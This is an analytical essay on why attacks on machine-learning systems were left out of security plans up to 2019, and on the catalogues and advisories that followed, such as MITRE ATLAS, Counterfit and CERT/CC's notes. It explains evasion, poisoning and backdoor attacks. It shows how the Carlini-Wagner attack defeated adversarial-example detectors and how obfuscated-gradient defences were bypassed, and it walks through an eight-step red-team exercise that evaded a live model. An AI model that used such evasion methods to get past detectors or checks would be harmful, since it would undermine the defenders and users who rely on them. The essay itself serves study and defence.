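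An earlier version of the estimate appears in C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019), which reports that Matheny said at a panel on 4 September 2019 that "less than one percent" of AI research and development funding went to AI security. In the later account, this became around 1%. Neither account gives a calculation, a list of budgets or a definition of security, or makes clear whether the figure refers to the United States or the world. The figure is best read as an insider's impression that the share was very small. Total spending on AI was large, so even a very small share could still have paid for an active field.

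CSET's *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Threats* (2019) records that Buchanan testified before a House subcommittee on cyber-security on 22 October 2019. In his prepared testimony, *Preparing for the Future*, he left out the 1% estimate but put the security of AI systems first among three subjects and called it the "most significant". He also told the members that it was imperative to develop AI tools for defence. A plan could have included both securing AI systems and using AI for defence.

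Current and former defence officials described the same imbalance. In Breaking Defense's *Rush To Military AI Raises Cyber Threats*, Frederick Chang, a former research director of the US National Security Agency who had chaired the National Academies workshop, complained that there had "not been a lot of work at the intersection of AI and cyber". Colonel Stoney Trent of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center added that few tools existed for testing whether AI systems could withstand hacking.

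Chang's remark about "little attention" is accurate for the main American, British and European cyber-security documents up to 2019, which treated AI as a tool or an economic asset or left it out. It is also accurate for most of the organisations that Microsoft interviewed. Taken literally, it is wrong about universities, where Siva Kumar and colleagues found the scholarship "booming". It is also too strong for governments as a whole, because by 2019 the United States had a research programme and a presidential order aimed partly at the security of AI systems. These came from the people responsible for AI policy and defence research, and had not yet influenced the plans that set out what security teams should protect.

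## Why attacks on AI were left out of the plans

At least six explanations for leaving attacks on AI out of the plans are plausible, and several could be true at once. Machine learning and security may have been separate professions. Attacks on AI may have been too rare to worry about, or the defences too unreliable to prescribe. Buyers may have left security to suppliers who were in a hurry to sell. Security procedures may have suited only coding errors, and discussion of using AI for attack or defence may have taken up the available attention.

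Most of the evidence comes from people who build AI systems in companies, and researchers collected nearly all of it after 2019. None of the researchers interviewed the officials who write national strategies, so the evidence is fairly good for companies but only indirect for governments.

### Two professions that seldom met

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. They found that the people who build models knew little about attacks on them, security staff seldom looked at models, and nobody was responsible for the work in between. These findings are what we would expect if the split between the professions was to blame. The researchers hired participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, without mentioning security, so the sample is unlikely to be full of people who already cared about it.

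Nearly half of the 21 participants did not know about attacks on machine learning, and 20 had never put a defence in place. Only one had tested a model against such attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for them. Many tested their models, but for accuracy or for odd inputs such as negative numbers. One promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model. This kind of test may catch careless mistakes but is unlikely to find an input that an attacker has calculated.

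Mink and colleagues link this ignorance to how people in the field learn. There is far more new material than anyone can read, so practitioners learn what a project, an employer or a degree requires, and hardly any of these required knowledge of attacks. Company security courses dealt with passwords and phishing. The three participants who had come across attacks on machine learning at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a specific defence. Only one participant, who worked in defence intelligence, had colleagues who specialised in machine-learning security.

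A data scientist at a bank said that the information security team was "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with the data scientists. When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting models, different participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. The teams that build AI also knew little about one another's work. This matters for poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with data during collection but the damage appears only once the model is in use. Several data scientists did not know how others had gathered the data they used, and some treated it as safe simply because it came from inside the company.

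Even participants who had heard of the attacks sometimes misunderstood them. One thought that an attacker would have to break into their company's servers to use adversarial examples. But the company let outsiders query its models over the internet, which already gave them the access such an attack needs.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports the same confusion in 15 interviews at European start-ups. One participant started on evasion but ended up talking about which keys the company used. Another, asked about backdoors in a neural network, thought of malicious Python modules. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary defence such as encryption or passwords. Eight mentioned a measure that would also hinder an attack on a model, such as having a person check the data, but they had often adopted it for other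 reasons. Four thought the client or another team was responsible for dealing with such attacks. Larger firms may differ. Two multinational companies that the researchers approached refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

The interviews are too few to show how common any of this was, but *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea. Of the 83 practitioners surveyed between July and October 2020, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks listed, which included poisoning and evasion. About two-thirds rated the security of models as important or very important, but they knew no more about it than the others did. A higher degree made no measurable difference either, while years of machine-learning experience helped somewhat. Awareness in the profession as a whole was probably lower, because people saw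 the survey's subject at the start and those unfamiliar with it may have dropped out. Of the 1,471 people who opened the survey, only 94 finished it, including 11 students whom the researchers excluded.

One would also expect concern about attacks on AI to depend more on training in security than on training in machine learning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern among 12 professionals. But ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, so the comparison by work experience depends on the two who had not, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

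*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger and more useful survey of 139 practitioners, of whom 82% said they knew about machine learning, 35% about security and 29% about attacks on machine learning. Those who knew about the attacks worried more about them and reported more safeguards at work. It is unclear whether the knowledge or the worry came first, because people who worry about a danger also read about it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviewed the literature and concluded that awareness was still low, but it adds little independent support because it relies partly on the survey by Boenisch and colleagues.

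The split between the professions is the best documented of the six explanations, but it cannot fully explain why the attacks were left out of the plans. Slightly more than half of the people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed knew about the attacks, and only one of them had a defence.

### Few attacks, and mostly simple ones

Some planners who knew about attacks on AI may have left them out of their plans because they saw no sign of them. Grosse and colleagues found few reports of attacks, and found that organisations that had experienced one had more safeguards than the rest, as this explanation would predict.

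Of the 139 participants, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning. Three described evasion, but two of those cases concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other two described poisoning. In one of these cases, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them. Of the remaining 19 answers, nine were too vague to classify, six described data breaches and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

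About half of the participants thought an attack on their AI within the next 12 months unlikely or very unlikely. Participants who called a particular attack irrelevant usually said that outsiders could not reach the data or the model, that the attack did not apply to their product, or that nobody would gain from it. Organisations had more safeguards if they had already suffered a circumvention, expected one or had used AI for longer. Their size made no clear difference. Many of these safeguards were general ones, such as documentation and incident response plans, so an organisation with many safeguards had not necessarily protected its models against evasion. Some of the recruiting took place in an online community for a toolkit that defends machine learning, which probably made the sample more alert than average.

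Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers ignore the methods in the research literature because easier ones work. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search will miss incidents described in other words, but the paper also presents three case studies.

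One case study concerns spam on Facebook, where a spammer has to get past four layers of defence. The top layer detects automated activity, which blocks attackers who query the system repeatedly in a short time. The second checks for illegitimate access, such as through a fake or stolen account, and the third checks whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's. Only the last layer evaluates the post itself, and this is the layer that researchers usually attack. A spammer whom Facebook blocks does not learn which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. A co-author of the paper worked for Facebook's parent company, and the case study gives no figures for how much spam gets through. It shows why an attack that succeeds against a single model in a laboratory may fail against a product.

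Another case study looks for adversarial examples among real phishing pages. A security company's detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages in July 2022 and marked 9,174 of them as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had changed the style of the imitated company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it or other parts of the page in 20. These simple tricks don't require the gradient descent common in research papers. The researchers admit that they cannot prove how anyone made a given page. Their sample also leaves out any adversarial page that the detector confidently marked as safe.

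The third case study is a contest in which teams had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners needed only 320 queries, but it took two specialists the full 42 days. Someone working alone needed 608 queries but finished by day 12. Researchers often judge how hard an attack is by the number of queries, but a criminal also has to consider the hours of skilled work it takes.

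Defenders were already dealing with attacks on learned behaviour, but probably filed them under phishing or spam. Blurring a logo so that an image classifier misjudges a phishing page is evasion, and it worked often enough that the company needed people to check the results. These findings therefore do not show that nobody attacks AI.

The research may have made the danger look less practical than it was. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed papers on defences against adversarial examples and found that well over fifty used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. It found no convincing real case in which the attacker needed a change that people cannot notice. Someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture because the viewers won't mind, a spammer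 writes the message from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) was especially critical of the example of a stop sign altered with stickers, which Comiter used to open his report a year later. An attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so the designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

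Gilmer and colleagues, who included Ian Goodfellow, one of the best-known researchers on adversarial examples, did not argue that AI needed no protection, and they expressly exempted earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion, where real attackers existed. But their advice had a limited effect on what researchers studied. Apruzzese and colleagues found that, of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% ran their experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. A security manager reading this literature could easily conclude that it was not relevant to their work.

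The shortage of visible attacks is a strong explanation for companies, whose safeguards did increase with exposure, but a weaker one for governments. In its 2018 strategy, the White House prepared for quantum computers although they could not yet break any encryption in use, so a lack of attacks did not always stop officials from planning.

### No dependable defence to prescribe

Standards and strategies usually tell people what to do, so they are hard to write about a danger that has no remedy. Two papers from 2017 and 2018 show how badly remedies for attacks on AI were lacking.

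By 2017 researchers had largely failed to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, and many were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Their attack starts with an image $x$ and looks for a similar image $x'$ that the network gives a wrong label of the attacker's choice. It does this by minimising

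$$\|x' - x\|^2 + c \cdot \ell(x').$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second, $\ell(x')$, falls as the network's score for the chosen label rises relative to the other labels, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If there is also a detector, the attacker needs an $\ell$ that falls only when the image fools both the network and the detector.

For a detector that is a separate neural network, Carlini and Wagner combined the two into one. Suppose the classifier gives each of its $N$ labels a score $Z(x)_j$, and the detector gives a number $D(x)$ that is positive when it raises the alarm. They added one more label, "attack", with the score

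$$(D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z(x)_j.$$

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If $D(x)$ is 0.5, the "attack" label scores 12, so the combined network flags the image. If the attacker lowers $D(x)$ to −0.5, the label scores only 4 and the image passes as normal. The attacker can therefore run the ordinary search on the combined network, just as they would on a classifier without a detector.

On handwritten digits, this detector had caught 98% of adversarial examples made by an attacker who did not know about it. It caught none from the new attack, which needed changes only about 13% larger on average. Six of the ten methods did significantly worse than researchers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. When the attacker did know, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple sets of images.

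The second paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defences accepted for a leading machine-learning conference that spring. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients. They hid the slope that gradient descent needs to follow, but did not remove the weakness. Biggio and colleagues had seen this happen naturally in 2013, when a network's nearly flat score made it look safer than it was.

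The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes several ways a defence can hide the slope. It can include a step for which the attacker cannot calculate a slope, or add randomness so that the slope changes with every attempt. It can also run the input through so many rounds of computation that the slope shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a way round each. For example, they replaced the step that blocked the calculation with a smooth approximation, and they averaged the slope over many random attempts. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly. Their paper appeared in February 2018, before the conference opened.

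By that July, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences that these two papers and one other had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported. An official who had made any of the 18 compulsory in 2018 would have forced companies to pay for very little protection. Much the same happened later with defences for language models.

Planners had good reason not to prescribe a technical cure for evasion, but that didn't justify leaving out the whole subject of attacks on AI. An organisation can keep a list of its models, record the queries they receive, hide precise confidence scores and check where its training data comes from without solving adversarial examples. Some defences against poisoning and privacy attacks also worked reasonably well in tests. Facebook's spam system could work with an imperfect classifier because three other layers stood in front of it.

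The failure of the defences also does not explain what ordinary companies did. None of the people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of a ready-made tool, and several said they would gladly use one if it came with their usual software. This suggests that they had not looked at defences and rejected them. Some defences make a model less accurate, which would have become an obstacle later. A participant who built financial forecasts said that the bank would not accept this because it did not want to lose money. The poor state of the defences probably influenced experts and standards bodies far more than it influenced companies.

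### Buyers, suppliers and deadlines

Many organisations do not build the AI they use. Buyers may assume that the supplier has made the product secure. Suppliers, however, win customers by releasing products early and gain little from protection that customers cannot see. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, made this argument about ordinary software in 2001. If it holds for AI, we would expect buyers to trust suppliers without checking, contracts not to mention attacks on AI, and developers to lack time to defend against them.

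Some practitioners trusted their cloud providers to handle protection for them. One participant in the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, who relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's cloud services, wrote, "I hope their default security support is enough to protect my models and data". Another, asked what had changed in their machine learning because of European data protection law, replied that they had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Several of the organisations that Microsoft interviewed also trusted their providers and toolkits in this way.

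Mink and colleagues heard from suppliers, whose clients often decided what a project had to include. Participants did not expect clients to know or ask about attacks on AI, though clients did ask about other kinds of security. One participant had taken security courses only to convince large clients that the firm looked after their data. As far as the researchers knew, no professional certificate covered attacks on machine learning, so clients could not make one a condition of hiring. A participant who trained models on clients' data accepted the data as supplied. In such a case, each side can believe that the other has dealt with the risk.

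Time and money were short as well. One participant said project schedules were so compressed that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". The participant from defence intelligence estimated that a proper team would need three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

The evidence about buyers is fairly convincing, though it consists of a few people's remarks. The evidence about suppliers is weaker. It shows developers under pressure to ship early, but nobody has compared companies that did so with companies that waited. Developers of ordinary software face the same pressure, yet laws, certificates and secure development procedures existed for ordinary software by 2019. Commercial incentives can therefore explain why nobody volunteered to go first, but not why AI lagged behind other software.

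### Procedures made for coding errors

That lag may be partly due to the procedures security teams follow, which rely on lists of known flaws, tools that inspect code and schedules for installing patches. A team can follow every rule and still miss an attack that doesn't show up in any of these. If so, large organisations with well-developed procedures should be hardly better prepared than small ones.

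The surveys seem to fit this. Boenisch and colleagues found no clear link between company size and how much staff knew, and they found companies of all sizes where nobody was responsible for model security. Grosse and colleagues found no link between company size and the number of safeguards. Both samples may have been too small to reveal a modest difference.

A team could miss these attacks because a tool that inspects code does not examine the data a model has learned from. Some participants in the study by Mink and colleagues had security teams that tried to break into their systems, but these teams tested the servers and connections and did not test the model. Others tracked a model's accuracy after release. A sudden fall might reveal poisoning, though only after the harm had begun, and a few well-chosen evasive inputs would hardly change the average accuracy.

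Developers use standard forms called "model cards" and "datasheets" to describe a model or data set, including its purpose and limits. Appel found that these standards also do not cover security and proposed adding a section for it. A new section might not achieve much by itself, because in a 2022 study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than one card in five had anything under risks and limitations.

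Siva Kumar and colleagues had found similar gaps at almost every stage of Microsoft's secure development lifecycle, so the procedures were almost certainly a poor fit for AI systems. It is less certain that this caused the neglect. Organisations can change their procedures quickly when they want to, and Microsoft rebuilt its own within months of the Code Red worm. The weakness in Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE number, so the CVE system could handle at least some flaws in learned behaviour before anyone had formally adapted it. The procedures seem more likely to have prolonged the neglect. When an attack wasn't on any list, nobody was assigned to work on it, and so there was no pressure to add it.

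### AI as a weapon and a shield

The last explanation is that attacks on AI may have received less attention because stories about criminals using AI are exciting and companies promote products that promise to stop those criminals. If so, we would expect the major publications on AI and security to discuss how attackers and defenders use AI but leave out attacks on the AI itself.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by 26 researchers from universities, campaign groups and companies, was probably the best-known report of its time on the subject. Most of it is about AI as a weapon, including phishing that criminals can tailor to each victim at little cost, automated hacking, drones and propaganda. But the report also lists poisoning and adversarial examples among the unsolved weaknesses of AI systems, and predicts that attackers will exploit them. It urges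 AI researchers to learn from computer security, for instance by using red teams and by reporting flaws to developers before making them public.

The most prominent report about AI as a weapon also covered attacks on AI, and a planner who read only the summary would have come across them, although readers may have remembered the drones better.

Official plans also do not support the idea that a focus on criminals' use of AI drew attention away from attacks on AI. The American, British and European documents up to 2019 gave criminals' use of AI hardly more space than attacks on AI, so it can't have crowded them out. A focus on using AI for defence fits the plans better, since British officials did present AI as a key tool for detecting and responding to threats.

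There is some evidence that companies took AI seriously as a weapon. Grosse and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yisroel Mirsky and others in which 22 organisations regarded 24 of 33 "offensive AI" techniques as significant threats. The study also covered attacks on machine learning, so it does not show that concern about one came at the expense of the other. Nobody appears to have measured whether attention to AI as a weapon or a shield reduced attention to its security. This explanation has the least support of the six.

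### Was it a sensible ranking of risks?

The best defence of this neglect is that security budgets are limited and organisations were right to spend them elsewhere. In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why anyone should give priority to adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past detection. He added that calculating such an example is easy for a criminal compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them. Few criminals will build such a tool while simple tricks like blurring a logo still work.

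Besides Berlin's remark, the evidence for this defence includes the small number of reported incidents, the layers around real models and the poor quality of the available countermeasures. The defence also fits the finding that organisations took more precautions when they had suffered an attack or expected one. For example, a company that uses a model to sort its own archive, and gives outsiders no access to it, loses little by ignoring evasion attacks.

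A small number of reported attacks doesn't show that attacks were rare, because organisations can't report attacks they don't notice. Five reports could mean five attacks that were all noticed, or 500 attacks of which organisations noticed one in a hundred. None of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, which suggests that organisations noticed only a small share. Mink and colleagues warn that the known cases may understate the true number. They mention attackers who poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-checking service, so that it flagged harmless files, and others who fooled the facial recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. A cyber-security specialist told Bieringer and colleagues of "plenty of cases" in which ordinary criminals had exploited gaps in AI systems, probably without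 knowing that the practice had a name.

The reply also has limits, because a small $d$ leaves room for many hidden attacks but is no evidence that they happened. The significance of the lack of reports also depends on the type of attack. If criminals evade a bank's fraud detector, money goes missing and someone will eventually ask why, even if nobody monitors the model. A thief who copies a model through ordinary queries leaves the original in place. Membership inference looks like normal use, and a backdoor does nothing until the attacker uses the trigger. The lack of reports is therefore fairly reassuring about large-scale evasion for profit, but hardly reassuring about model theft, privacy attacks or backdoors.

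Ranking a risk low is also different from never having considered it. Seven of the 15 people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, so they had at least assessed the risk, rightly or wrongly. A quarter of the practitioners in the Boenisch survey had not heard of any of the attacks, so they could not have assessed it. Many companies probably arrived at a defensible position by accident, which leaves nobody with a reason to revisit it when the company connects its model to the internet or uses it for more important work.

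On balance, giving these attacks a low priority was reasonable for many companies around 2019, especially where outsiders could not reach the model. Having nobody in charge and no records was much harder to justify, because a company needs a responsible person and records to notice when its priorities are out of date. Mink and colleagues similarly advised companies to watch for attacks and prepare to respond rather than rush into particular defences, because new defences often fail.

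The defence is less convincing for governments. A company can reasonably count only its own losses, whereas a national strategy is supposed to cover harm to hospitals, power grids and people who never chose the product. Governments can also pay for research when no remedy exists, as the United States did through DARPA. The main strategies do not mention weighing attacks on AI against other dangers and ranking them lower. The split between professions may be the better explanation here too, since work on the security of AI came from defence research and AI policy, while other officials wrote the cyber-security plans. This is an inference from who published what, and only the people who drafted the strategies could confirm it.

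## Catalogues of attacks and the first official advice (2020 to 2022)

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains several of the standard reference lists in computer security, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of ways to attack machine-learning systems. Eleven other organisations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. The matrix filled one of the gaps that Microsoft's interviewers had found, the lack of a shared catalogue of attacks on models.

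### How the catalogue works

Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) argued that protecting machine learning was a job for ordinary security analysts. The matrix copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary networks, so that analysts would not have to learn a new system. This was sensible, since more than 80% of companies already used ATT&CK in their security work, according to a survey cited in Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. Microsoft also reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over the previous four years, but gave no figures.

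A tactic is what an attacker wants at a given stage, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. A technique is one way of achieving it. Each column of the table lists the techniques for one tactic, so analysts can trace an attack across the columns. Every technique has a permanent number, a description and links to cases in which someone used it. This helps analysts at different companies tell when they have seen the same attack, and a team can check whether it would notice each technique in a column.

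Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK, with some adjustment. MITRE uses "persistence" for keeping access despite restarts and changed passwords, and an attacker may achieve this in an AI system by leaving poisoned training data behind. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, two tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers how much access the attacker can get to the model, from sending queries over the internet to holding a copy of its file. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model and using it to calculate misleading inputs.

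An early case in the catalogue, which PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* reproduces, shows how the pieces fit together. A Microsoft team set out to disrupt one of the company's own internal cloud services, and the record breaks the operation into eight steps:

1. *Reconnaissance.* The team gathered information about the model it wanted to attack.
2. *Initial access.* It entered the network with a valid account.
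3. *Collection.* It found the model's file and the training data.
4. *Exfiltration.* It copied both out of the network by conventional means.
5. *AI attack staging.* Working on its own copy, it calculated inputs that the model would misjudge.
6. *AI model access.* It reached the live model through an exposed interface.
7. *AI attack staging.* It tried the inputs on the live model to check that they worked there too.
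8. *Impact.* It sent them in earnest and evaded the model.

The first four steps require almost no knowledge of machine learning. A company could have stopped this attack by protecting its accounts better or noticing a large file leaving the network, without solving the problem of adversarial examples. In Microsoft's experience, attackers combine phishing and other familiar methods with attacks on models in this way. Microsoft also found that attackers often steal a model so that they can evade it later, as the researchers who copied Proofpoint's email filter had done.

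But this was an exercise, and so was the Cylance case, which PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* also takes from the catalogue. Microsoft and MITRE had checked that the attacks they included worked against systems in real use, a higher standard than most academic papers met, but this didn't show that criminals were using them. For its first five years, the matrix didn't label techniques by the evidence behind them, so readers had to look for it in the individual cases. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records the addition of these labels. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it.

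MITRE relaunched the matrix in June 2021 as a website called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). The table below shows its growth. The launch figures come from MITRE (2021), and the 2026 figures come from CyberDefenders and EC-Council, a body that certifies security professionals.

| | June 2021 | September 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
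| Techniques | 30 | 66 | about 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | about 69 |
| Countermeasures | none listed | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 57 |

Much of the recent growth concerns language models and AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools, accounts or other software. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and that ATLAS now has a new release every month. MITRE (2026) has used the catalogue to analyse attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identify the techniques attackers depend on most.

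Sixteen companies took part in that project, including five banks, a hospital group and Microsoft, so some large organisations find ATLAS worth their staff's time. The number of entries in ATLAS doesn't show whether a typical company has ever checked its own models against the list.

### Attacking one's own models

A red team ran the Azure exercise. Red teams attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Facebook already had an AI red team, and by late 2020 a team in Microsoft's cloud division routinely assessed the company's most important models. Microsoft had also published guidance on identifying possible attacks on a model, and rules for deciding how urgently to treat reported attacks (a "bug bar").

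In May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a free program that began as a collection of scripts for attacking particular models inside the company. Will Pearce, one of the two researchers who had fooled Proofpoint's filter, had since joined Microsoft and helped to build it. Counterfit gives testers a common set of commands for running published attacks. A tester who can send inputs to a model and read its outputs can choose an attack, run it and keep a log. The model may be on the tester's computer or in someone else's cloud, and may handle images, text or tables of figures.

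This made testing much easier for security staff used to ready-made attack tools. But attacks on ordinary neural networks are expected to succeed. A test can show how much effort the attack took and whether anyone noticed, but it doesn't fix the weakness.

Free tools also existed before 2021. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had been available since 2018, and CleverHans and Foolbox were older. But the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of none of them, so a lack of software is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Using Counterfit required someone whose job was to run it, and most companies had no such person.

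### A vulnerability without a vendor

MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* describes the new catalogue as a response to weaknesses that come from "inherent limitations" of machine-learning algorithms. It is harder to issue a warning about these than about ordinary vulnerabilities, which belong to particular software or hardware.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates warnings about software flaws, first published a note on a single product, the Cylance malware detector. It reported that products connected to the company's services since 21 July 2019 should have received a patch, but that the patch might not stop every similar attack. On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a note about a whole method of training models.

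That method is gradient descent, which attackers apply to a model's input and developers apply to its weights, to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that anyone able to influence what such a model classifies could force it to make mistakes. Put formally, let $f(\hat{\theta}, x)$ be the label that a trained network with weights $\hat{\theta}$ gives to an input $x$. If that label is $y$, the attacker can find another input $x'$ such that

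$$\|x' - x\| < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{\theta}, x') = y' \neq y,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change and $y'$ is a label of the attacker's choice. As a statement about every $\epsilon$, however small, this goes too far. An input that lies some distance from the boundary between two labels keeps its label if the change is small enough, and the provable defences that Zico Kolter had presented in 2019 guaranteed exactly this for handwritten digits. The warning is much safer as a description of how companies normally trained their networks, and CERT/CC's plain-language version does refer to "currently-standard usage".

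The attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary machines. CERT/CC cited a March 2019 test on a closed course in which stickers on the road made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. CERT/CC knew of no practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training and surrounding the model with other layers of protection.

The subject fitted badly into the standard form CERT/CC used for its notes. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the flaw belonged to no particular product. The severity fields are blank, so the score is 0. A security team that read the note had nothing to install and often couldn't tell which of its products were affected, because vendors rarely disclose which algorithms their products use.

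### What a CVE number would change

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which shares three of the note's four authors, then considered what would happen if such flaws received CVE numbers. It points out that much security work depends on these numbers. A scanner identifies the version of a program and looks up the CVE numbers that apply to it. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have one, so when a federal rule tells agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, they usually take it to mean those in the database. A flaw without a number may therefore prompt no action, even if researchers know it well.

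Spring and colleagues concluded that gradient descent seemed to qualify for a CVE number under the rules of the time. If a method could not be used securely, one number was meant to cover all the products that used it. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm, had set a precedent by receiving its own CVE number. But engineers could replace MD5 with something stronger, while nobody had a secure replacement for gradient descent.

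Spring and colleagues also tried to score the flaw on the standard severity scale, which assumes a reasonable worst case. Someone could carry out the attack remotely and automatically, without an account or any action by the victim, and the worst case might be a car crash. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, although CERT/CC's published note gives it a 0. The researchers thought the fault lay with the scale, because the danger depends on what the model is used for, and the same algorithm can steer cars or sort holiday photographs.

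Several of their colleagues at CERT/CC objected to giving the problem a vulnerability number. Nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody could be responsible for fixing it, and many models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require staff to fix every numbered vulnerability by a deadline, which is impossible if no fix exists. These analysts preferred to list the problem as a weakness, a general type of mistake like those in CWE, MITRE's companion list to CVE. CWE already had an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly.

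A second thought experiment assigned the number to a trained model instead. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used models for detecting people in images. A warning about those two models could be much more specific than one about gradient descent. In response, a site that relied on them might require staff to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is less likely to fool.

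If flaws in trained models received CVE numbers, every product containing a model would be released with an open one, because every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Researchers might stop sharing models if they thought a CVE number would discredit their work. Spring and colleagues expected models to add at most several hundred numbers a year, compared with the 20,000 that CVE issued in 2019. That estimate looks low now that public repositories hold more than a million models.

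Assigning CVE numbers would also expose a conflict over when to disclose attacks. Security researchers usually warn a product's maker and allow time for a repair, whereas machine-learning researchers tended to publish an attack as soon as they had written it up. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation on whether to assign the numbers. Their most persuasive argument for doing so was that it would help teach machine-learning researchers the language system owners use, whereas most earlier efforts to bring the two fields together had taught system owners the language of adversarial machine learning.

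### How CVE handles AI flaws now

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), in force since August 2024, forbid organisations that assign CVE numbers from basing a decision solely on a product's use of AI. These organisations may give a number to a product that someone has modified to be malicious, for instance with a backdoor. They should normally refuse one for a "detection bypass", unless the product fails to detect a specific pattern that its supplier explicitly says it detects. This last rule is meant for antivirus and other security products in general, but it also applies to many evasion attacks on AI systems. The trick that got malware past Cylance would probably not receive a number today unless the supplier called it a vulnerability.

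The maker of a product usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw receives a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) excludes "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its own rules, from its policy on CVE numbers. It also generally assigns no numbers to flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. These exclusions fit the purpose of CVE numbers, which is to tell people what to patch, but they mean the public list omits many problems in the AI services people use most.

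NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument for leaving models out of the CVE system. NVIDIA asks whether a model has failed at its intended task in a way that breaches security, and whether a CVE number would help users repair that particular model. It answers no to both in almost every case, because any model that accepts unlimited queries is open to copying, membership inference and adversarial inputs. It compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands correctly, and the fault lies with the website that passed them on. NVIDIA makes one exception for models with a deliberately planted backdoor, because a CVE number could tell people which file to avoid.

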